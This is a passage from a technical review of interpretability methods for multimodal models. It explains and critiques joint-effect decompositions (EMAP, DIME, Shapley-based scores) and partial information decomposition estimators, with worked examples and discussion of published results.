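Hessel and Lee use this formula in EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive projection, and Lyu and colleagues use it in DIME. With $N$ examples, the model has to score every caption with every photograph, which takes $N^2$ runs, mostly on mismatched pairs. Hessel and Lee give an example with three pairs:

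| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Caption 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Caption 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.2 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

For caption 2 with its own photograph, the additive part is 1.63 + 1.07 − 0.6 = 2.1. The model's score is 3.0, so the joint effect is 0.9.

Hessel and Lee also prove that no other additive scores approximate the model's scores with lower squared error over all $N^2$ pairs. The joint effects sum to zero in each row and each column, so changing the additive part cannot reduce this error.

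### The same model with different reference data

The averages depend on which inputs go into them. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the photograph shows a glass table and $x_2$ be 1 if the caption contains "glass", and let both be 0 otherwise. The model is

$$M = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2,$$

so it gives one point for each sign of glass and two more if they occur together. If each input is 1 with probability $p$ and the averages combine them independently, the joint effect is $2(x_1-p)(x_2-p)$.

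| Inputs | Score | Joint effect if each is 1 half the time | Joint effect if each is 1 nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Only one is 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.18 |
| Both 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.62 |

When both inputs are 1, the joint effect falls from 0.5 to 0.02, even though the model and the inputs have not changed. If nearly every caption contains "glass", a photograph of a glass table almost always gets the two extra points, so they count as the photograph's own contribution. If the reference is a single pair with both inputs 0, the joint effect is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2.

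These numbers are all valid. Statisticians call this kind of split a functional ANOVA decomposition, and *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes that it depends on the chosen distribution of inputs. Two hospitals that analyze the same model on their own patients may therefore find different joint effects, so a reported joint effect is hard to interpret without knowing the reference data.

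### Accuracy without the joint effect

To test whether joint effects help a model, Hessel and Lee replaced its scores with their additive part and measured accuracy again. They did this for LXMERT on VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs that often pairs the same question with photographs that need different answers. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%, compared with 23.4% for always giving the most common answer.

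The results were very different on seven tasks built from social media posts. On six of them, removing the joint effect lowered performance by at most 0.2 points. One of the six was classifying the sentiment of tweets, where the best model had 80.9% accuracy and an additive linear model had 76.1%. The additive part of the best model still scored 80.7%, so its lead over the linear model probably came from processing each modality better. Many researchers would have attributed that lead to cross-modal interaction. On three of the seven tasks, removing the joint effect changed fewer predictions than retraining the model with a new random seed.

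EMAP's accuracy test detects only joint effects that change a model's answers, so unchanged accuracy does not show that the joint effect is zero. Suppose a model's score is $x_1x_2$, it answers "yes" above 0.5, and the two inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The additive part of the score is 0.75 when both inputs are 1, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is. The additive part alone gives the same answers as the full model, even though the joint effect is 0.25 or −0.25 for every pair of inputs.

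### DIME: which words and regions matter

DIME combines the decomposition with LIME, a common method for explaining single predictions. LIME divides an input into pieces, such as image regions or words, and switches off random selections of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from the pieces that remain. A piece with a large positive weight supports the answer, and one with a negative weight counts against it. Lyu and colleagues run LIME separately on the additive part and the joint effect, changing one modality at a time, so each prediction with two modalities gets four explanations.

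For the question "What is the table made of?", the contribution of the image alone to the answer "glass" came from the bottle, the wine glass and the table. The joint effect came from the table alone. Because the image-only explanation shows that the bottle also raised the score, Lyu and colleagues go too far in concluding that LXMERT certainly identified the table, and not the bottle, as the reason for its answer. The highlighted regions do not show which effect was larger.

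Applying LIME directly would repeat all $N^2$ runs for each of its $S$ altered inputs. DIME computes the $N^2$ scores once and stores them. Altering a photograph changes only the scores in its own column, so each explanation needs $S \times N$ new runs. With 50 reference examples and 1,000 altered inputs, that is 50,000 new runs plus the initial 2,500, instead of 2.5 million.

Lyu and colleagues first tested DIME on synthetic data where they knew the right explanation. Each example had two inputs, each a list of ten random numbers, and the label depended on the sum of all 20 numbers plus the dot product of the two lists. For the first input, DIME's explanations of the additive part and the joint effect had correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 with the truth. Plain LIME's single explanation had correlations of 0.70 and 0.63 with the same two targets. LIME explained the score well but could not separate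 its parts. Even a perfect explanation of the undivided score would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each effect, because it would contain both in equal amounts.

They then tested two image-and-text models, LXMERT (2019) and MDETR (2021), by replacing the question while keeping the photograph. The explanation of the image's own contribution barely changed, with a cosine distance of 0.001 for LXMERT and 0.005 for MDETR. The explanation of the image's part in the joint effect changed much more, by 0.808 and 0.295. The small distances are good evidence that the calculation works but little evidence about the models, because the formula already averages the question out of the image's own contribution.

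In a further test, five annotators looked at 52 of LXMERT's predictions and judged whether each depended mainly on the text, the image, their interaction or a mixture. Their average confidence was 2.23 out of 5 with plain LIME and 3.77 with DIME. Their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they always saw the LIME explanation first, so some of the added confidence may come from looking at each prediction a second time. Nobody knew the right category for each prediction, so the study could not measure whether their judgements became more accurate.

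### Shapley scores with and without a joint effect

Shapley values fit neatly into the same decomposition. If the missing input comes at random from the reference data and $g_1$ averages to zero, the first modality's Shapley value is

$$\phi_1 = g_1 + \tfrac12 g_{12}.$$

Each modality's Shapley value is that modality's own effect plus half of the joint effect, which is why the averaging and matching models in the report's opening example had the same values.

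MM-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, calculates Shapley values for individual words and image patches and adds up their absolute sizes. The text's share is

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{words}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{words}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{patches}} |\phi_j|}.$$

When models judged whether captions matched photographs, CLIP's text share was 50.3% on true pairs. LXMERT's was 35.5% on true pairs but 62.8% on mismatched ones, so describing LXMERT as a "visual" model would be accurate for only some inputs.

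MM-SHAP has no separate term for the joint effect, so a share near 50% does not show whether a model adds its inputs or compares them. It also sums absolute values, so two patches that contribute 0.5 and −0.5 add 1 to the photograph's total, even though together they leave the score unchanged.

InterSHAP, introduced by Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treats each modality as a single player and reports the joint effect separately. It uses the Shapley interaction index,

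$$\phi_{12} = \tfrac12\,[v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing)],$$

which is half of the joint effect. Subtracting it from a modality's Shapley value leaves only that modality's own effect. For one example, the score is therefore

$$\text{InterSHAP} = \frac{|g_{12}|}{|g_1| + |g_2| + |g_{12}|}.$$

In the binary model with both inputs equal to 1, this is 20% if each input is 1 half the time and 3.4% if each is 1 nine times in ten.

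Wenderoth and colleagues average the signed effects over a whole data set before taking absolute values, so opposite effects can cancel. For example, a model that judges whether a caption fits a photograph might have a joint effect of 0.5 on the "fits" score for matching pairs and −0.5 for mismatched ones. If both kinds are equally common, the average is zero. Measuring effects on the score of the answer the model chooses avoids this, because the joint effect is then positive for both kinds of pair.

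*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates the interaction index for every pair of image patch and word. In one example, a model was given an image of the inside of a refrigerator and answered "orange" when asked the colour of a white bottle top. The question had strong positive interactions with colourful objects lower down, which suggests that they led to the mistake. The paper also summarises each prediction by the positive share of its interactions. This summary is less useful, because it lies between 0.41 and 0.62 in all ten of the paper's examples, and random errors around zero would give about 0.5.

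| Method | Model runs | Separate joint effect? |
|---|---|---|
| EMAP | $N^2$ for $N$ examples | Yes |
| DIME | $N^2$ once, then $S \times N$ per explanation | Yes, with words and regions |
| MM-SHAP | About twice the number of words and patches per example | No |
| InterSHAP | 4 per example, with one fixed replacement per modality | Yes |
| MultiSHAP | Samples × patches × words per example | Yes, for each patch and word |

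### Three or more modalities

With three inputs, the full decomposition has three single effects, three pairwise effects and one effect of all three together. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) gives the formulas, which continue the same pattern. For example, the pairwise effect of the first two inputs is the average of $M$ over the third input, minus the overall average and the single effects of the first two inputs. Calculating all the averages from $N$ examples takes $N^3$ model runs, or 125,000 for 50 examples. Lyu and colleagues consider this very computationally demanding and tested DIME only with two modalities.

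InterSHAP runs the model $2^M$ times per example for $M$ modalities, which is practical for three or four. For each pair of modalities, it averages the four-term difference over the cases where the other modalities are present or missing. It has no separate term for an effect that requires three modalities at once, so it spreads that effect over the pairs.

This distorts the percentage. If a model's output consists only of a three-way effect, the six pairwise entries (two for each pair) add up to 1.5 times that effect, and the three single-modality entries are each −1/6 of it. InterSHAP is then 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 75%, although no modality has any effect by itself. For a purely four-way effect, it is 67%.

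Wenderoth and colleagues found that the score fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four, on tasks meant to require all of them. They offer two other reasons for the drop. The label was true only if exactly one modality contained a 1, so finding a 1 in two modalities was enough to determine it. The networks also learned the larger tasks less well. They could not rule out that InterSHAP itself contributed to the drop, and the 75% example shows that it can.

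### Inputs that never occur together

Every method in the table runs the model on mismatched or incomplete inputs, and what replaces the original input can affect the score more than which model is tested. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) studied models that predict the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue slides and gene activity. For a model with cross-attention, the InterSHAP score was 3.03% when they replaced a missing modality with its average embedding, 3.51% when they used another patient's embedding, and 12.13% when they used zeros. They attribute the higher score to embeddings unlike any the model had seen, and warn that high scores elsewhere may have the same cause.

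Statisticians have also extended the decomposition to inputs that depend on each other. *SAILS* (2026) describes a version of the zero-average condition that can weight combinations by how often they occur, so unnatural combinations have little influence. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit way to calculate such a decomposition. The resulting joint effect is uncorrelated with the single effects, but the single effects can be correlated with each other, so their sizes no longer split the output into separate shares.

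If the inputs always match, no weighting can show whether the model has a joint effect. In the binary model, the only pairs would then be (0, 0) with a score of 0 and (1, 1) with a score of 4. The additive formula $2x_1 + 2x_2$ gives the same scores, and so does $4x_1$. Detecting a joint effect, like running a conflict test, requires pairs whose inputs differ.

### Probabilities, logits and single answers

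The size of the joint effect also depends on the scale of the output. Most classifiers add up evidence as logits and then convert these into probabilities, which can create a joint effect that the logits do not have. EMAP and DIME use logits, while InterSHAP uses probabilities.

Wenderoth and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blood cell types from RNA and proteins. For B-cell progenitors, which made up only 97 of the 7,132 cells, the probability rose from 0.007 to 0.53, and the joint effect accounted for 0.45 of that increase. They infer that the model relies on combining the modalities for rare cell types. But some of the joint effect may come from converting log-odds to probabilities. If RNA and proteins each added 2.5 to the log-odds, with no joint effect on that scale, either alone would raise the probability from 0.007 to only 0.08, while both together would raise it to 0.51.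 The joint effect on the probability would then be 0.51 − 0.08 − 0.08 + 0.007, or about 0.36. Repeating the analysis on logits would show how much of the 0.45 comes from the conversion. Swift and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using the logarithm of the risk.

A model that returns only its chosen answer is even harder to analyse. Lyu and colleagues tried DIME on such a model by giving the chosen answer a score of 1 and every other answer −1. The explanations were often meaningless, because switching off a few words or regions did not change the answer. Larger changes, such as replacing a whole modality, can still change it, but the cut-off between answers then creates a joint effect that the underlying score does not have. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and a model answers "yes" when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5. The score is additive, but changing one input changes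 the answer only if the other input is 1.

### Models that generate text

A generative model can produce a different sentence each time its input changes. Researchers usually handle this by recording the model's answer to the complete input, then measuring how the score of that answer changes when they alter the input.

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) applies MM-SHAP in this way to two models that answer multiple-choice questions about music. Qwen-Audio was right 44% of the time, with an audio share of 0.23. MU-LLaMA was less accurate, at 30%, but had a higher audio share of 0.50. When Qwen-Audio had to describe the music instead, its audio share rose to 0.73, so the low share reflects the questions as much as the model. Audio can also affect an answer when its share is low. When Qwen-Audio correctly reported a bell, the part of the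 recording with the bell raised the score of the word "bell".

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found that text contributed more than images in every generative model and task they tested. Images contributed more when the models explained their answers than when they produced the answers.

The way researchers divide the input into features can change such results considerably. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) treats the video, the question and the answer options as three modalities, with frames and words as features. For FrozenBiLM on one set of questions, the video accounted for 9% of the total contribution, but its share was 31% when they compared the average frame with the average word. For models that take many frames, the video's share is larger in total than per feature, because each frame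 contributes little but the frames add up. They used only 50 to 60 questions per data set because Shapley values for long videos take so much computation.

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that write out their reasoning. They measure how far the log-probability of a complete response falls when they mask the image, the text or both, then calculate Shapley values from the three drops. If the drops were 6, 4 and 7, the image would receive 4.5 and the text 2.5. These values estimate each modality's overall share, but they do not show which image regions mattered.

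A model can predict later words from earlier ones. If a response begins "The surface is transparent", the model can predict "glass" without using the image again. Yuan and colleagues therefore trace each patch's influence through the words of the reasoning, which requires access to the model's internals and can't be done with queries alone. In one example, the relevant patch, an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence on the answer and 2nd after they added up all the indirect paths.

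*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) extends the approach to robots that act on images and instructions. It measures how inputs from an earlier and a later phase of a task jointly affect success and reports this interaction separately from the Shapley values.

### A joint effect is not synergy in the data

A joint effect describes how a model calculates its output, while synergy is a property of the data, namely the information about the label that the two inputs provide only together. Wenderoth and colleagues trained networks on four kinds of synthetic data to show how much the two can differ. The last column gives the drop in F1 score, in points, when EMAP removes the joint effect.

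| What the label depends on | InterSHAP | F1 lost without the joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| One modality | 0.2% | 0 |
| A combination of both | 98.0% | 43.5 |
| Information present in both | 38.6% | 1.8 |
| Nothing, because the labels are random | 57.8% | 0.6 |

The network trained on random labels had nothing useful to learn, yet more than half of its behaviour came from joint effects. When both modalities carry the same information, a network can develop a joint effect by answering "glass" only if the photograph and the caption both indicate it, although either would be enough to give the answer.

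Conversely, the data can contain synergy even when the joint effect is small. If the task is to tell whether two independent binary inputs are both 1, neither input alone always settles the answer, but the additive score $x_1 + x_2$ with a cut-off of 1.5 is always right.

This limits what the brain tumour study can show about biology. Swift and colleagues found that joint effects made up only 3.0% to 4.8% of the output in four types of model, including one that explicitly multiplies the two modalities. This is good evidence that the models mostly add the contributions of slides and genes, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not show that the two are biologically independent. They also report that the more accurate models had smaller joint effects, but this pattern is weak because there were only four models and one of the three differences from the least accurate model was not statistically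 significant.

Researchers now use InterSHAP to show that a new training method makes models combine their inputs better. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) treats a higher score as strong evidence of richer complementary interactions. The result for random labels undermines that interpretation, because a model can score high without combining any useful information. The paper also reports that the InterSHAP estimates were too noisy to compare methods on test sets of 686 and 138 examples, even over 15 random seeds.

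*MSCR* (2026) also counts how often the multimodal model is right when separate audio and video predictors are both wrong. Unlike InterSHAP, this measure takes into account whether predictions are correct. But an additive model can also be right in these cases, by adding audio and video evidence that are each too weak to decide the answer alone.

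## Measuring redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, measures synergy in bits. It also measures redundancy, the information about a target that either of two sources can provide, and uniqueness, which only one of them can. For sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, the four terms have to satisfy

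$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S, \qquad I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2 .$$

Ordinary mutual information supplies the three left-hand sides, which is one equation too few for four unknowns. It does fix the difference

$$R - S = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y).$$

FactorCL's shared term equals redundancy minus synergy, $R - S$. For judging whether a random caption fits a photograph, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1 bit, so the term is −1 bit. If redundancy and synergy are equally large, the term is zero and doesn't show that either is present.

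### A definition by optimisation

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues. The definition is based on the assumption that redundancy and uniqueness should depend only on how each source relates to the target separately. Only synergy may depend on which values of the two sources occur together.

Let $p$ be the true distribution, and consider every distribution $q$ that keeps each source's relation to the target:

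$$\Delta_p = \{\,q : q(x_1,y) = p(x_1,y) \text{ and } q(x_2,y) = p(x_2,y)\,\}.$$

Among these distributions, find the one in which the two sources together reveal least about the target, and call that amount $I_{\min}$. Then

$$S = I_p(X_1,X_2;Y) - I_{\min}, \qquad U_1 = I_{\min} - I(X_2;Y), \qquad U_2 = I_{\min} - I(X_1;Y),$$

and $R$ follows from the equations above.

**XOR.** Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Neither flip alone gives any information about $Y$, so each combination of $x_1$ and $y$ has probability 1/4, as does each combination of $x_2$ and $y$. A distribution in which all eight combinations of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ are equally likely has these same pairwise probabilities, but in it $X_1$ and $X_2$ give no information about $Y$ even together. So $I_{\min}$ is 0, and the one bit that the two flips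 jointly give about $Y$ in the original distribution is all synergy.

**AND.** Now let $Y$ be 1 only if both flips are 1. The last column shows the distribution that gives $I_{\min}$.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ | True probability | Probability under the best $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

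$Y$ is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits, and the two sources together remove all of it. $Y$ is always 0 when $X_1$ is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $X_1$ is 1. Knowing $X_1$ therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so $X_1$ alone provides 0.311 bits and, by symmetry, so does $X_2$.

The distribution $q$ keeps both relations. For example, $X_1 = 1$ and $Y = 0$ occur together with probability 1/4 in both columns. But under $q$ the two sources are always equal, so the second adds nothing to the first and the pair provides only 0.311 bits. No distribution in the set can give a lower value, because the pair always provides at least as much information as either source alone. The result is 0.5 bits of synergy, no unique information and 0.311 bits of redundancy.

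Under the definition Amit and colleagues use, AND has no unique information, because each input reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ in exactly the same way. They write that it has some, however, because a 0 in either input determines the output.

Two independent coin flips have nothing in common, so a perfect shared representation of them would be empty. Yet they have 0.311 bits of redundancy about $Y$, so redundancy in PID does not measure what a shared representation contains.

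### What the estimators approximate

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs and captions, and an embedding has thousands of continuous coordinates, so every estimator simplifies something.

**CVX.** The constraints fix the distribution of $Y$, so minimising the information is the same as maximising the uncertainty $H_q(Y \mid X_1,X_2)$. This problem is convex, and standard software can solve it exactly. Liang and colleagues' CVX handles variables with up to about 100 values each, and continuous inputs must first be grouped into bins or clusters. The approximation comes from this grouping and from estimating the table of probabilities from limited data.

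When data are limited, estimates mostly overstate synergy. Suppose two sources and a target are unrelated and each has 20 equally common values. If we estimate information by counting combinations in 10,000 examples, each source appears to carry less than 0.03 bits about the target, but the pair appears to carry more than half a bit, because the examples are spread over 8,000 possible combinations. Nearly all of that spurious information would count as synergy.

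**Iterative fitting.** Amit and colleagues solve the same problem faster. Their solver starts by assuming that the sources are independent for each value of the target, then alternates between two steps. The first spreads the probability of each pair of source values evenly over the target's values. The second rescales the resulting table until it matches $p(x_1,y)$ and $p(x_2,y)$ again. For AND, the starting table assigns probability 1/12 to the row where both sources are 1 and $Y$ is 0. One round raises this to 0.136, and further rounds approach the correct 1/4. The solver needs no training, but like CVX, it relies on clusters.

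**BATCH**, Liang and colleagues' other estimator, accepts continuous sources. For each batch of examples, two neural networks score every combination of first input, second input and label. A rescaling step makes these scores match two classifiers, each trained on one modality. Training then searches for the scores under which the two inputs together carry the least information about the label. The result depends on the classifiers, the networks and batches that each cover only a small part of the distribution.

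CVX and BATCH both recover the exact values for XOR and AND. On high-dimensional synthetic data they do much worse:

| The label depends on | Reference value | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors in both modalities | $R$ 0.58 | $R$ 0.16, $S$ 0.05 | $R$ 0.29, each $U$ 0.02 |
| Factors in the first only | $U_1$ 0.56 | $U_1$ 0.16, $S$ 0.05 | $U_1$ 0.30 |
| Separate factors from each, combined | $S$ 0.56 | $S$ 0.14, $R$ 0.07, $U_2$ 0.01 | $S$ 0.15, $R$ 0.11, each $U$ 0.02 |

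The largest term is always the right one, but its estimate is far too low, especially for synergy. The reference values are also approximate. Liang and colleagues derive the totals from the best model's accuracy and treat the last row as pure synergy. AND shows that a label computed from two independent sources can also have redundancy, so some of BATCH's 0.11 bits may be correct.

**PID Flow.** Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, estimate PID for hidden states with thousands of dimensions. They compress the states with principal component analysis and use a normalising flow, an invertible neural network, to make their distribution roughly Gaussian. Mutual information between Gaussian variables has a simple formula. They then set

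$$R = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

instead of searching over distributions.

An invertible transformation preserves mutual information if it acts on each variable separately. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) uses such transformations in Flow-PID, an earlier method with a similar name. Wu and colleagues' theorem also assumes separate transformations, but their appendix describes flows that transform a source and the target together, which can destroy the information they want to measure. For example, if $y$ is $x$ plus independent noise, the invertible map from $(x, y)$ to $(x, y - x)$ leaves two independent variables.

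**Estimates for single examples.** The methods so far describe a whole data set. Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, calculate all four terms for each example. With $h(x) = -\log p(x)$, which is large for unusual inputs, the redundancy is

$$r = \min\{h(x_1), h(x_2)\} - \min\{h(x_1 \mid y), h(x_2 \mid y)\},$$

and the other terms follow from the same equations as before. On a set of video clips, playing an organ had high redundancy between picture and sound, while shovelling snow relied on the picture and blowing one's nose on the sound. The method is also fast. It took about eight minutes on a data set of 101 kinds of food, compared with almost 17 hours for BATCH.

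A drawback is that $h$ depends on the scale of continuous features. Doubling every coordinate of one modality's embedding doesn't change its mutual information with the target, but it can change which modality has the smaller $h$, and so can change the redundancy.

These estimators therefore differ in how they define redundancy, as well as in how accurately they estimate it. The table applies the three rules to exact probabilities. In the last row, the task is to report both the wall colour, which only the photograph shows, and whether the caption is formal, which only the caption shows.

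| Task | Optimisation | Minimum rule | Single-example rule, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | $S$ 1 | $S$ 1 | $S$ 1 |
| AND | $R$ 0.311, $S$ 0.5 | $R$ 0.311, $S$ 0.5 | $R$ 0.561, each $U$ −0.25, $S$ 0.75 |
| Two separate facts | each $U$ 1 | $R$ 1, $S$ 1 | $R$ 1, $S$ 1 |

In the last row, the optimisation gives the sensible answer. The other rules give one bit of redundancy between two unrelated facts, only because each source supplies the same amount of information. Yang and colleagues report a close match to the optimisation's values for OR, which is AND with the 0s and 1s exchanged. However, they added noise to the bits, which affects which $h$ is smaller.

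### What goes in as source and target

PID describes the data if its sources are the original inputs and its target is the correct answer. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses this setup to describe test questions. Liang and colleagues estimate that 75% of the information is synergistic in VQA 2.0, the set of questions about photographs on which LXMERT lost a lot of accuracy without joint effects. They estimate 83% for CLEVR, whose questions are about computer-generated scenes. Human annotators rated the interactions in both data sets as purely synergistic.

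Applying PID to a model's predictions instead of the correct answers doesn't necessarily show which inputs the model uses. For the model that names a table's material from the caption alone, PID gives one bit of redundancy, because the photograph predicts the model's answer just as well as the caption does. A decomposition based on replacing each input with noise in turn would attribute the whole bit to the caption.

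The sources can also be hidden states inside the network. PID then describes what can be predicted from the states at particular locations, regardless of which input their information came from. Three recent studies of vision-language models choose different sources and reach very different conclusions.

### Amit and colleagues: shares of unique information

Amit and colleagues take text and image embeddings from inside a model as the sources and its output embeddings as the target, and sort all of them into clusters. They score each modality by its share of the unique information,

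$$C_i = \frac{U_i}{U_1 + U_2}.$$

In the original version of their study, they tested four models on six sets of images and text. Text's share was above 50% in 23 of the 24 cases, usually by a modest amount. It ranged from 48.6% for PaliGemma2 to 65.2% for SmolVLM, both on the task of judging whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs.

The score is 0/0, and so undefined, for XOR, for AND, and for a photograph that shows the material paired with a caption that names it, because neither source has any unique information in these cases. It therefore cannot be used for the kinds of interaction that PID was designed to distinguish. With real data the two unique terms are rarely exactly zero, but if both are tiny, estimation errors determine the score.

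The omitted terms can be large. In SmolVLM, on a set of science questions, synergy ranged from 0.25 to 0.48 bits across layers, while text-unique information ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 bits. Amit and colleagues' May 2026 version covers six models and attributes the imbalance between modalities to low synergy. The score alone could not show this because it omits synergy.

One of their own checks casts more doubt on the score. When they replaced the text with meaningless filler, the text's share fell only from 57.4% to 52.3%. Filler cannot supply half of the useful information about an answer, so either the estimate is mostly noise, which would push both shares towards 50%, or the embeddings at the text positions contain information from the image. The text's share also changed with the direction of cross-attention, from 44.7% in one direction to 61.5% in the other, so the score may partly reflect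 where a network stores information.

### Xiu and colleagues: two kinds of task

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applies BATCH to 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The sources are the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and the target is the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Each model runs on the full input, then with noise in place of the text, then with noise in place of the image.

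Synergy and language-unique information were usually the largest terms. The models had high synergy on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and POPE, which asks whether an object is present. Synergy was lower and language-unique information higher on Reefknot, which asks about relations between objects, and PMC-VQA, which asks about medical images. Xiu and colleagues call the first two tasks synergy-driven and the last two knowledge-driven.

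To check that synergy reflects reliance on the image, they removed the image and measured how far accuracy fell. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Language-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
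| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the first two benchmarks, models with more synergy are clearly more accurate and lose more accuracy when the image is missing. On Reefknot, neither correlation with accuracy is statistically significant. On PMC-VQA, the two correlations are almost equal, so the term "knowledge-driven" describes where models get their information better than it describes what makes them good at the task.

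The image-removal check supports the claim that synergy tracks dependence on the image, but it does not show that the models combine the image with the text in any sophisticated way. The study's design makes that hard to tell, because replacing the text with noise also removes the question and the answer options. A model that sees only the image can hardly know which letter to choose. In a Reefknot example reported by Xiu and colleagues, all four models gave every option 25% in this condition. $R + U_1$ equals the information from the image alone, so both terms must then be small on average, and most of what the image contributes must appear as synergy. POPE is a partial exception, with noticeable redundancy, perhaps because its answers are always yes or no.

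*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the information from video and sound while keeping the text instruction in every condition. In the three models tested, unique information dominated, mostly from the video, even on questions designed to need both video and sound. The modalities and tasks differ from those in Xiu and colleagues' study, but the contrast suggests that part of the synergy measured there arises only because a model needs the question as well as the image to answer. Fang and colleagues also broadly reproduced the earlier patterns on 20 vision-language models and six benchmarks, but they used a very similar procedure, so the agreement is weak evidence that the procedure is sound.

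Replacing the image with noise may also fail to give the text-only prediction that PID requires, which is the average of the full model's predictions over the images that could accompany the text. In one example, Gemma3 correctly identified Massachusetts on a map, but favoured Vermont when it had only the text. Xiu and colleagues count this preference as language-unique information, although it favours a different answer from the one the model gave with the map. They acknowledge that their single-modality tests are approximate.

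Some of the correlation with accuracy may also come from answer format. If a model gives the option letters little total probability, the procedure treats its prediction as uniform, which removes information from the decomposition. Such a model is also likely to begin its answer with something other than a letter, which is marked wrong.

This could also affect the training results. Xiu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 in two stages, first adjusting only the connection between its image encoder and language model, then fine-tuning the language model on questions and instructions about images. Synergy appeared almost entirely in the second stage, and they conclude that the model learns to combine its inputs then. But language-unique information was also negligible before that stage, even though the language model was already fully trained. One explanation is that the model had not yet learned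 to answer with a letter.

These objections apply less to the contrast between model families, because every model went through the same tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 1.11 bits of synergy on MMBench and Gemma3-4B had 0.17, and the two families kept the same order on the knowledge-driven tasks. The values hardly changed when Xiu and colleagues summarised the embeddings in other ways. For the Qwen models they were identical to three decimal places, which suggests that the results depend almost entirely on the three predictions rather than the embeddings.

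### Wu and colleagues: almost everything is "language-unique"

Wu and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six kinds of question from GQA, a data set about real photographs. They used only questions that the models answered correctly, at least 900 of each kind. The two sources at each layer are the average hidden state over the image positions and the average hidden state over the question positions. The target is the logit of the correct answer.

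Vision-unique information peaked in the first layers and then declined, while language-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19. At the last layer, about 82% of the information was language-unique. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network translates visual evidence into language representations early on, then computes its prediction from those representations.

The paper's abstract puts synergy at the last layer below 2%, but its table contradicts this. For LLaVA-1.5, synergy averages 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%, and ranges from 2.5% to 11% depending on the kind of question. Synergy is still small, so the correction does not change the overall conclusion.

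More seriously, the minimum rule always sets at least one unique term to zero, yet both are well above zero in several rows. For example, LLaVA-1.5 has 15.40 language-unique bits and 5.31 vision-unique bits for questions about categories. Averaging several estimates could produce such values, but applying the stated formula once cannot.

The totals are also implausible. If the logit has a Gaussian distribution, 22.28 bits about it would mean that the hidden states leave only about four parts in $10^{14}$ of its variance unexplained. Wu and colleagues advise caution with absolute values and trust the order of the terms and the general trends more. The trends are at least reproducible with their method, since the curves for the two models had an average correlation of about 0.96.

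To test the translation explanation, they blocked attention from the question to the image in every layer of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise. All three rose for questions about spatial relations and logical selection, but not for the other four kinds. They interpret a higher total as the result of a less efficient route. It could equally mean that the logit has become easier to predict from the hidden states.

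### Can these results all be right?

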